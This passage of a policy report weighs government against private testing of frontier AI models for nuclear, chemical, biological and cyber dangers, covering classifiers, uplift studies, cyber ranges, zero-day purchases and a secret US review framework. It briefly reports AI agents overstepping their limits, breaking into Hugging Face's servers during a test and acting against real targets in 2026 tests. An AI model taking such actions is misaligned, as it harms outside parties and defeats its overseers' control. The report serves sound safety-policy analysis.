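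Checking the classifier was harder because NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations. They used synthetic prompts instead, which Anthropic generated from examples that NNSA supplied. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether each prompt had the right label. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

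Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, the day Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful synthetic prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% correctly overall.

These figures describe the filter, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons or whether it could help anyone build one.

These results are also weak evidence about false alarms. The classifier's only mistakes were missed harmful prompts, so the two percentages together imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Dangerous nuclear conversations are very rare among real users, so even a low rate of false alarms would matter. If people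 held 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects for every 10 dangerous ones, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones would flag about 1,000 of them, along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

The prompts were probably easier to classify than a real attempt would be. Anthropic acknowledges that they were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, whereas actual conversations proved "more complex and surprising". A competent spy would presumably split a suspicious question into several harmless-looking ones. Repeated rounds of refinement may also have inflated the final score, unless Anthropic used new prompts for the final test.

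Anthropic has since run the classifier on a share of live conversations. It wrongly flagged some that only discussed Middle East news, but a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was switched on. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate for live use.

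Even so, the case shows how a government can use a secret finding without releasing it. Officials test the model using everything they know, then give the developer a list of warning signs without the reasons behind them. The developer uses the list to build a defence, which the officials assess. The developer receives only the list and the assessments. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so one decision by NNSA about what it could release might serve several developers.

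Under this arrangement, the developer cannot know what the officials left off the list, and neither could a private assurer that Anthropic hired to check the classifier. The assurer could measure how well the classifier follows NNSA's indicators, but it would need to see the classified findings behind the indicators to judge them.

### Would a chatbot help anyone build a bomb?

Sceptics doubt that a chatbot adds much to a nuclear weapons programme. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large plants, rare equipment and many skilled people. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified his work. Phillips concluded that governments needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, because almost any intelligent person could produce such a design. Zhang and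 Henderson, who tell the story, ask whether restrictions on information are the right tool at all, given how many people may soon have access to capable models.

A model trained on public text could combine public facts into dangerous information, even though it has no secrets to leak. *The Progressive* case was about public facts that became dangerous in this way.

The sceptics are probably right about a lone attacker, who would still lack plutonium even with a better design. Their case is weaker for a government that already has reactors and engineers and could use a model to solve problems faster. But if the sceptics are right in general, the tests that most depend on government are also the least likely to uncover a new danger.

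A developer that relies on a government for one kind of test can apparently lose it over an unrelated dispute. After a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products. The statement left open whether NNSA could continue testing Claude.

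Classified testing of other companies' models has expanded. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI similar to its May 2026 agreement with Microsoft, and that all three companies' models will be tested in classified environments. In June, NNSA (2026) announced its first cloud system with agency-wide approval for Restricted Data up to the Secret level. The system's first users are scientific computing projects, but a system like this could presumably host models too.

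The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the House on 27 July, would set up a seven-year programme in which the national laboratories test advanced AI systems for nuclear risks. It would apply only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). These companies would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information. In effect, the bill would extend NNSA's voluntary arrangement with one developer to all large developers and make it mandatory.

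### Chemical weapons: controlled substances, mostly open science

The main limits on chemical weapons work apply to materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans the weapons but lets each member state keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine, drug development and protection. Ordinary laboratories may make tiny quantities for research or medicine, but not for protective work such as testing gas masks. In the UK, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires a government licence to make, hold or use these agents even for a permitted purpose.

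Britain's protective work centres on Porton Down in Wiltshire, a site of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Its scientists handle real nerve agents, and they identified the one used in the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. AISI partnered with Dstl in February 2025, when the government renamed the institute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded that a security label should not excuse superficial scrutiny and that testing needs to be independent of partnerships with AI companies.

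These controls hardly affect the usual kind of chemical test, in which people put questions to a model and chemists mark the answers, because nobody needs a licence to read an answer. They matter if a tester wants to find out in a laboratory whether a model's instructions for a controlled agent would work. A commercial assurer could not normally do this, and few people would want it to. Dstl could, at least in principle, but its experience is probably useful more often. A chemist who has worked with an agent knows which steps go wrong in practice, and published papers tend to leave that out.

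Government experts have helped to write unclassified tests too. *EAIRA* (2025), a proposed method for evaluating AI research assistants, includes CHEMRISK, a set of questions on the risks of energetic materials such as explosives. Specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, helped to develop CHEMRISK. On a small part of the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 0.6 for molecular synthesis.

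DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, is the clearest example of a government and a company dividing such work. Scale and CAISI signed a cooperative research agreement in February 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with and that the government picked chemistry. CAISI and other government specialists then advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories. Scale contributed its experience of building tests. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions.

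*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions on subjects that include molecular design, synthesis, purification and the handling of information. PhD-level reviewers checked each question before it was added. The questions are meant to be ambiguous, so that the same answer could help a graduate student with an experiment or someone with worse intentions.

Scale ran more than 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one, an uplift of about 16 percentage points.

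The models often identified a question as open to harmful use but answered it anyway. Their ratings of the questions' danger agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Sehwag told FedScoop that Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The uplift figure needs care because someone with a chemistry degree is hardly a beginner, and Sehwag's announcement gives neither the number of participants nor the uncertainty in the percentages. A better score on ambiguous chemistry also shows greater danger only if the questions resemble the steps at which people trying to make weapons fail. Whether they do depends partly on the judgement of the government's specialists, who helped to choose the categories. Scale has not said whether those specialists drew on classified knowledge, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company could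 have produced an equally good list of categories from published sources.

Scale AI wrote in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) that government agencies offer expertise "no outside evaluator can replicate", but Fenkell said that Scale could easily build such benchmarks in any other field the government cares about. Scale sells evaluation services to governments, so it has a commercial interest in a system where officials set the questions and contractors do the work.

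Scale withheld the DualChem questions so that developers could not train their models on them. This form of secrecy does not require a government, since any firm can do the same with a secure server and a confidentiality agreement.

### Biological weapons: published science and private experts

No country has a biological counterpart to the Restricted Data rule. British laboratories must notify the Home Office before they keep certain dangerous pathogens, but this duty does not apply to a firm that only asks a model about them. Researchers publish methods for growing, altering and studying viruses because medicine depends on them. Thousands of people outside government understand this literature, and a private assurer can hire some of them, so companies and non-profits have been able to run large uplift studies on biological risk without classified material.

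One of the largest such studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covers biological weapons as well as chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (together, CBRN). It tested a pre-release frontier model. The researchers worked for Amazon, which develops its own Nova models, and for a private firm, Nemesys Insights. They invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part. Participants knew only a little science. For the biological part, they had to have passed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject.

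Each participant received a scenario with a fictional attacker, a target, an agent and a budget, and wrote a plan for the remaining steps. One group used only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third group used only the internet on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second. This design makes it possible to measure how much the model helps people write a plan separately from how much it helps them improve an existing one.

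In the study, 67 experts marked the plans without being told which ones the model had influenced. Some were scientists with doctorates or experience of weapons, and others were specialists in terrorism or had long careers in the armed forces, intelligence or the police. Each plan's scores were based on four to six assessments. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the marking scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

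| Field | Plans written with the model | Instruction rated expert-level | Experts' average estimate that delivery would succeed | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% | No |

The delivery column gives the lowest of the expert groups' average estimates. Radiological weapons, the only ones with material uplift, spread radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion. Amazon responded by adding examples of these dangers to the model's training and updating its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the threshold.

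This is good evidence against the broadest claims about governments' advantages in testing. A company and a small private partner recruited their own experts, found a danger in a sensitive field and fixed it before release. Some of the experts had gained their expertise in government, but the company and its partner could hire them on the open market.

The nuclear part, however, was about acquiring nuclear material and smuggling it across a border. Its technical markers came from a pool that included people with decades of experience at reactors. Although this private study set out to cover nuclear weapons, it left out weapon design, the subject on which state secrecy is tightest. The Restricted Data rules may be one reason for the omission.

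The biological result is less reassuring than the "No" in the table suggests. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened. The rule for material uplift was also strict. In chemistry, the model improved the non-scientific parts of plans that people revised, but not enough to count as material uplift. Amazon staff helped set the rule and judge the model, in which the company had an interest. That is a reason to want an outside assurer, but not necessarily a government one.

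Zhang, Knight and colleagues reached a more worrying result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study. They compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). The novices with models consistently did better, and on several sets they also beat trained experts. Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. No government tester was among the named partners.

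The two studies are hard to compare directly because Amazon and Nemesys asked people to plan an entire attack and let them use one model, while Scale and SecureBio set separate problems and allowed several. A novice might well solve problems on a screen and still produce a poor plan, or produce a good plan and fail in the laboratory. An older study by the research organisation RAND, which Gupta and colleagues describe, found no significant difference between teams with and without a language model, but it had only 15 teams and used models from 2023.

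Together, the two recent studies do not establish whether frontier models make a biological attack much more likely. More participants would narrow the margins of error but would not show which of the two tasks is closer to what an attacker has to do.

### What secret knowledge would add

A government might know better than a private assurer where attackers get stuck. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises testers to look there. Gupta and colleagues based their attackers on real ones and set one of their thresholds from how often known attempts had succeeded. But intelligence agencies may know of plots that never became public. If those plots failed at different steps from the famous ones, a test based on the public record would concentrate on the wrong steps.

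A private assurer can still build a respectable threat model from public cases, although it will not know what relevant information remains secret. For example, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent on the Tokyo underground in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. Researchers have published detailed studies of its failures.

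Governments also hold records of their own weapons programmes, including the biological programmes run by Britain, the US and the Soviet Union. These records should show which problems took skilled teams months or years to solve, which journal articles about successful experiments rarely reveal. Officials have released part of this history, and former insiders have written memoirs. The rest is sensitive because a list of the hardest problems and their solutions would help an attacker as well as a tester.

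Old files can also mislead. The US ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, before genetic engineering existed, and a step its scientists could not complete may now be sold to laboratories as a service. State programmes also aimed to make weapons for armies, in quantities that a terrorist would not need. A practising virologist without security clearance might judge some steps better than an official with a complete archive. The best use of such records is probably to correct a threat model that outside scientists have already written.

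Secret knowledge could be most valuable for checking that proxy tests track the dangerous tasks they stand in for. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks no longer reveal much about what is new in the latest models. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant" to real risks. Testing that theory requires comparing those tasks with the real dangerous tasks.

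A government could check whether a proxy test works without revealing anything about a weapon. Its scientists could write questions about the dangerous task, put them to a series of models on a classified network, and give the same models the proxy test. If the models that do well on the proxy also do well on the secret questions, and weaker models fail both, the government can tell private assurers that the proxy works. If the scores diverge, it can tell them to stop using the proxy.

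An assurer with an approved proxy could then test each new model without the government, except for an occasional recheck. Rechecks would be needed because developers might train their models on the proxy tasks, deliberately or by accident, and raise the scores without changing the dangerous skill. The method would work best in chemistry and biology, where many harmless tasks need similar skills. In nuclear weapon design, a proxy close enough to be informative might itself contain Restricted Data, and the government could then share that test only with firms it had cleared.

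## Cyber-attack knowledge and links to intelligence agencies

Governments have less of a lead in cyber security than in nuclear weapons, because banks, software companies and security firms fight off attacks every day and employ many of the people who understand them. Intelligence agencies still know things that those people don't, because they collect unreported software flaws and intercept hostile groups' messages. This knowledge could improve a cyber test, mainly by helping testers interpret the score. But AISI seems to have needed none of it for its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, probably the best-known cyber test of 2026. The US has meanwhile given the National Security Agency (NSA) a central part in testing, and outsiders can now check much less of what the government does.

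### What an intelligence agency can add

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not know about and so has had no days to fix. Agencies such as the NSA and GCHQ keep some zero-days so that they can break into foreign systems. Zero-days would also be useful to testers, because a model that finds and exploits one must have worked out the attack for itself. If a hacking task uses a flaw that is already public, the model's training data may have included a description of the flaw and code that exploits it, so the model may succeed only by recalling them.

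An agency that lent testers a zero-day would risk revealing it, because most frontier models run on the developer's servers and a successful attack would appear in the developer's logs. The agency could instead run the model on a classified network, as US nuclear officials did with Claude, but it would probably still lend only flaws it was willing to lose. Testers can avoid risking secret flaws by using ones that became public after the model's training data ends, or by planting new ones in copies of real software, although planted flaws may be easier to spot than programmers' accidental mistakes.

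Knowledge of hostile groups is probably more useful to a tester than a stock of software flaws. Suppose an agency intercepts a ransomware gang's messages and learns that the gang has bought access to 40 companies, but has only one member who can get from an office computer to the servers that hold the backups. A model that could do this step would let the gang attack many more of those companies at once. Testers who knew this would write more tasks for that step and worry about even a moderate score on it.

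Private firms also know a lot about cyber-attacks. Some clean up after break-ins and others sell reports on criminal groups, so they know in detail how successful attackers work. They see less of the attacks that gangs planned but dropped for lack of skill, which are the ones a capable model could make possible.

Agencies also know how well-defended networks behave. Most large organisations run software that looks for intruders and employ people to respond to its alarms. The NCSC helps to defend British government systems, so it should know how such networks are set up and how quickly their defenders notice an attack. A private assurer can buy the same detection software, hire people to watch the alarms, and ask a bank or power company for its network plans, but it could not easily copy a military network.

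Finally, an agency can warn the people at risk. If testers find that an unreleased model can exploit a flaw in hospital software, the vendor has to write a patch and the hospitals have to install it, preferably before the model comes out. A private tester can report the flaw to the vendor, as security researchers routinely do. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NSA, its civilian counterpart CISA, and British, Dutch and Japanese cyber-security bodies issued joint guidance on disclosing flaws. No private tester can make anyone install the patch, but CISA can order US civilian agencies to do so, and the NCSC can quietly brief the companies that run essential services.

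The US set up a clearinghouse for such warnings, called GOLD EAGLE, in July 2026. It takes in reports of flaws, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the patches. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it sits in the Treasury, and companies, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source software providers take part. A private body could run a similar service, but companies would hesitate to send it their most serious flaws without legal protection. GOLD EAGLE appears to rely on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share such information. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which a US non-profit filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules, notes that this protection lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 and that Congress has since renewed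 it only for limited periods.

### The US order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the NSA its role in testing. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary scheme for obtaining models.

The secret test is a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly build it and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. NIST is only consulted, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, does not appear in the order. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could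 help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, which are organisations that get a model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before even the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, though news reports often described the period as a wait before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

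The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing them. A developer may therefore refuse to take part, or may release a model that worries the NSA. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck called voluntary review the "legal ceiling" for an executive order, arguing that the president could not have gone further without Congress.

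He was probably right about compulsory testing, but the government had other ways to put pressure on a developer. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic, the first time it had used this authority to control access to an AI model. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Other developers deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme presumably know about this episode.

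### The framework that nobody has published

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. It did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The order did not classify the framework itself, but an official told Axios that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

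Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended White House briefings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed one, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Officials from several offices would carry out the review. These officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release.

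The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the strongest Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. An unnamed source familiar with the discussions said that it relies on companies wanting the US government's favour, and that China does not care about this. The NSA can download those models once they are released, so their omission is less of an obstacle to testing.

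Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of substance blacked out. The two sides then reached an agreement, but the administration still refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

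Some AI companies know about as little about the review as the public does. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies the White House did not brief may decline to submit their models for this reason. Private assurers don't know the threshold or the tasks behind it, so they cannot offer to check whether a model is likely to be covered.

### A cyber test without secrets

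Two months before the order, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shown how much testers could learn about a model's hacking ability without a classified benchmark. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports how the model performed when AISI's testers told it to attack simulated targets.

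AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, which each test a specific skill. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI then used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which it had built to test whether a model could chain many skills together. The range simulates a company's network, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

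The attacker's goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. To get there, it has to survey the network, exploit weak machines, steal passwords, move from one computer to the next and take apart some of the software to see how it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from earlier runs on the range, reports that the agent in those runs worked in a standard loop, in which the model picks an action, sees the result and picks another. The agent had some specialised tools and Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of hacking programs. Longer runs could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

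Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 11% to 60%.

The AI Security Institute found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the gap between the two versions of Mythos. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is better evidence of progress because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

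The published details don't suggest that the method depended on secret information. Any competent security company could build a simulated office network, and the attack follows a sequence that appears in many public reports of real break-ins. AISI described the range in a public paper. Private advice from colleagues at the NCSC may have shaped some of the steps, but a private assurer with good engineers could have built a similar test and would probably have reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview. It would have had more trouble getting access to the model, and perhaps paying for 100 million tokens per attempt.

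The range had no active defenders and none of the defensive software that real networks often have, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, and could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Secret knowledge could have helped answer that question. AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and incident responders, which a private firm could also do. But the NCSC would be a better judge than a private firm of whether the simulated defences were as good as those of a typical hospital or water company.

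The NCSC could also help AISI use the result to warn organisations. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, and directed them to the NCSC's existing advice. A private assurer could have repeated this public guidance, but a company is more likely to act on it when it comes from the national authority.

### Could a private firm buy unknown flaws?

A private assurer that wanted to test models on zero-days would have to find or buy them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about zero-days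 on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

At those prices, the flaws for a 20-task test would cost $1 million to $2 million. A small non-profit would struggle to afford this, but a frontier developer would not. Canal's range is one executive's estimate, and prices vary enormously. Brokers have publicly offered several million dollars for a way to take over a phone without its owner doing anything. A test could leave out flaws of that kind, since a model that can exploit an unknown flaw in ordinary business software already has a worrying skill.

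The test would also become less useful over time, because a zero-day stops being one when the vendor discovers it. A tester who runs a model on the developer's servers may also reveal the flaw to the developer on the first attempt. If half of the 20 flaws became unusable each year, replacing them would cost another $500,000 to $1 million annually.

The price of software flaws is a smaller obstacle for a private testing firm than what it does with them after buying them. If the firm keeps 20 flaws secret so that it can test the next model, everyone who uses the affected software stays exposed, and anyone who broke into the firm could steal 20 working ways into other people's computers. The sellers may also have sold the same flaws to criminals. Buying flaws also adds to demand, which encourages researchers to sell to the highest bidder instead of telling the software vendor.

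A responsible firm could avoid most of these problems by testing quickly and then reporting every flaw it bought to the software's vendor. This has a respectable precedent in a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The firm's purchases would make software safer, but it would need new flaws for almost every test. It would also have to check that it was not paying someone under sanctions.

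A cheaper approach is to have the model look for new flaws. One frontier developer dismissed Canal's concern by suggesting that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder". Letting the model attack other people's live systems would be reckless, especially after agents in AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic tests acted against real targets in 2026. It would be reasonable to have the model search copies of open-source software on an isolated machine, with experts confirming its findings and reporting them to the software's maintainers. The weakness is that nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so a model that finds nothing may have missed a flaw or may have had none to find. A failure is informative when the tester has planted or bought a flaw, because the tester then knows that there is something to find.

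Intelligence agencies have an advantage over private assurers because they already know of software flaws, can store them securely and have legal authority to use them. The advantage is modest because agencies have good reasons to avoid using those flaws in tests and private firms have workable substitutes.

### How CBEST uses official intelligence

The Bank of England lets private testers benefit from official intelligence through CBEST, a scheme it has run since 2014. Private companies attack the live systems of banks and other important financial institutions as a real hostile group would, and only a few people inside the institution know that the attack is a test. Making a simulated attacker realistic is also difficult when testing AI models.

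The bank and its supervisors first agree which services matter most, such as payments. A threat-intelligence company then studies the bank from the outside. It reports which groups might attack the bank, how those groups work, and what they could learn about the bank before attacking. It also writes attack scenarios. A penetration-testing company carries these out against the bank's live systems while the bank's security staff, who have had no warning, try to detect and stop the attack. Afterwards, the bank agrees a repair plan with its supervisors.

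Private companies do most of the work in CBEST and supply much of the intelligence. The bank hires and pays both companies, which need accreditation from CREST, an industry body, whereas the NCSC itself approves companies for CHECK. The state provides a supervisor whose request a bank can hardly refuse, and it reviews the intelligence. The NCSC can compare the proposed scenarios with what it knows about the groups concerned and suggest changes, without having to show the testers the secret reports behind its comments.

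AI testers could copy this part of the scheme. A private assurer would write a threat model from commercial intelligence, and the NCSC would recommend emphasising some steps more or others less. The assurer would then build and run the tasks. It would have to accept some advice without knowing the reasons, and the NCSC might sometimes have to stay silent because even a hint would reveal a source. The review would also be harder than it is for a bank, because a general-purpose model could help many kinds of attackers against many kinds of victims. But an hour of an intelligence officer's time might correct a mistake that would otherwise affect every task in the test.

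The authority would be harder to copy. Financial supervisors have legal powers over banks, and no British body has comparable powers over AI developers.

CBEST also shows that secret tests can produce public lessons. The Bank of England does not disclose how individual banks performed, because that would help attackers. But it does publish weaknesses that recur across many tests, so institutions outside the scheme can check for them too.

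### The costs of working with intelligence agencies

In June 2026, a week after Trump's order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's account of the story. The instruction followed growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing inside the government.

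The pause has had exceptions. CAISI's joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July, and NIST published its draft guidance on uplift studies in November. The instruction seems to have mostly affected assessments of American models, which are the reports a private assurer would most like to compare with its own results.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the secrecy within weeks. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He pointed out that CAISI had published serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped businesses decide what to avoid. He argued that published findings also help the researchers outside government who evaluate AI.

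CAISI has also lost some of its independence. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters, citing The Information. The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI leadership. These changes may give testers better access to intelligence reports, but they also make it harder for CAISI to publish anything the White House would dislike.

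Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. These could be simple errors, like the mistakes in task instructions that AISI disclosed in its incident report. If the NSA's benchmark had a broken task, a developer might see only that its model was covered.

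Private testers showed how useful openness can be after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI invited the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They studied about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and published their analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Protect Democracy. This meant other developers could change their practices within weeks. Protect Democracy was suing the government when it drew this comparison, and a report on an accident reveals less than a list of secret test tasks. Still, officials could have published a similar account of their methods without revealing the tasks.

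Intelligence agencies also use software flaws to spy, so unlike ordinary testers, they sometimes prefer a flaw to stay open. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England because many organisations had not installed the patch.

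Both the US and the UK have formal procedures for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the vendor. AI testing could strain those procedures. A model that the government receives 30 days early might find dozens of serious flaws during a test. Companies that use the software would want patches, while the NSA's hackers might want to keep a few of the flaws secret. Under the June order, the NSA both decides which models are covered and helps run the clearinghouse that coordinates patches. There is no public evidence that it has held back a flaw found this way, but outsiders probably wouldn't know if it had.

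A private assurer does not gather intelligence, so it has no such reason to leave a flaw unfixed. It has a different conflict of interest, because the developer often pays it and can stop giving it models to test.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Developers could train their models on a published benchmark, which is why Scale AI withheld its DualChem questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for the same reason. Developers could also tune a model to score just below a published threshold. Tasks that contain real zero-days or intercepted plans would endanger people if they leaked. Criminals might also use detailed reports on unreleased models to choose which one to steal or wait for, and to learn which kinds of attack it does best.

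The White House maintains that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. This is a good reason to withhold the tasks, the threshold and some of the results. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who may use a developer's model, how the government chooses trusted partners, and what a company can do if it disagrees with a decision, because a criminal would gain little from reading them.

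The critics mostly object that these rules are secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Protect Democracy's lawsuit does not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

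Even the parts that must stay secret could be checked independently. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national-security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the NSA's standards. These are private or university bodies that work under long-term government contracts. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. They could probably catch a broken task or a badly chosen threshold. They would be less able to counter the NSA's interest in leaving flaws unfixed, because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which pays for much of their work.

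## Skilled staff, money, computing power and time

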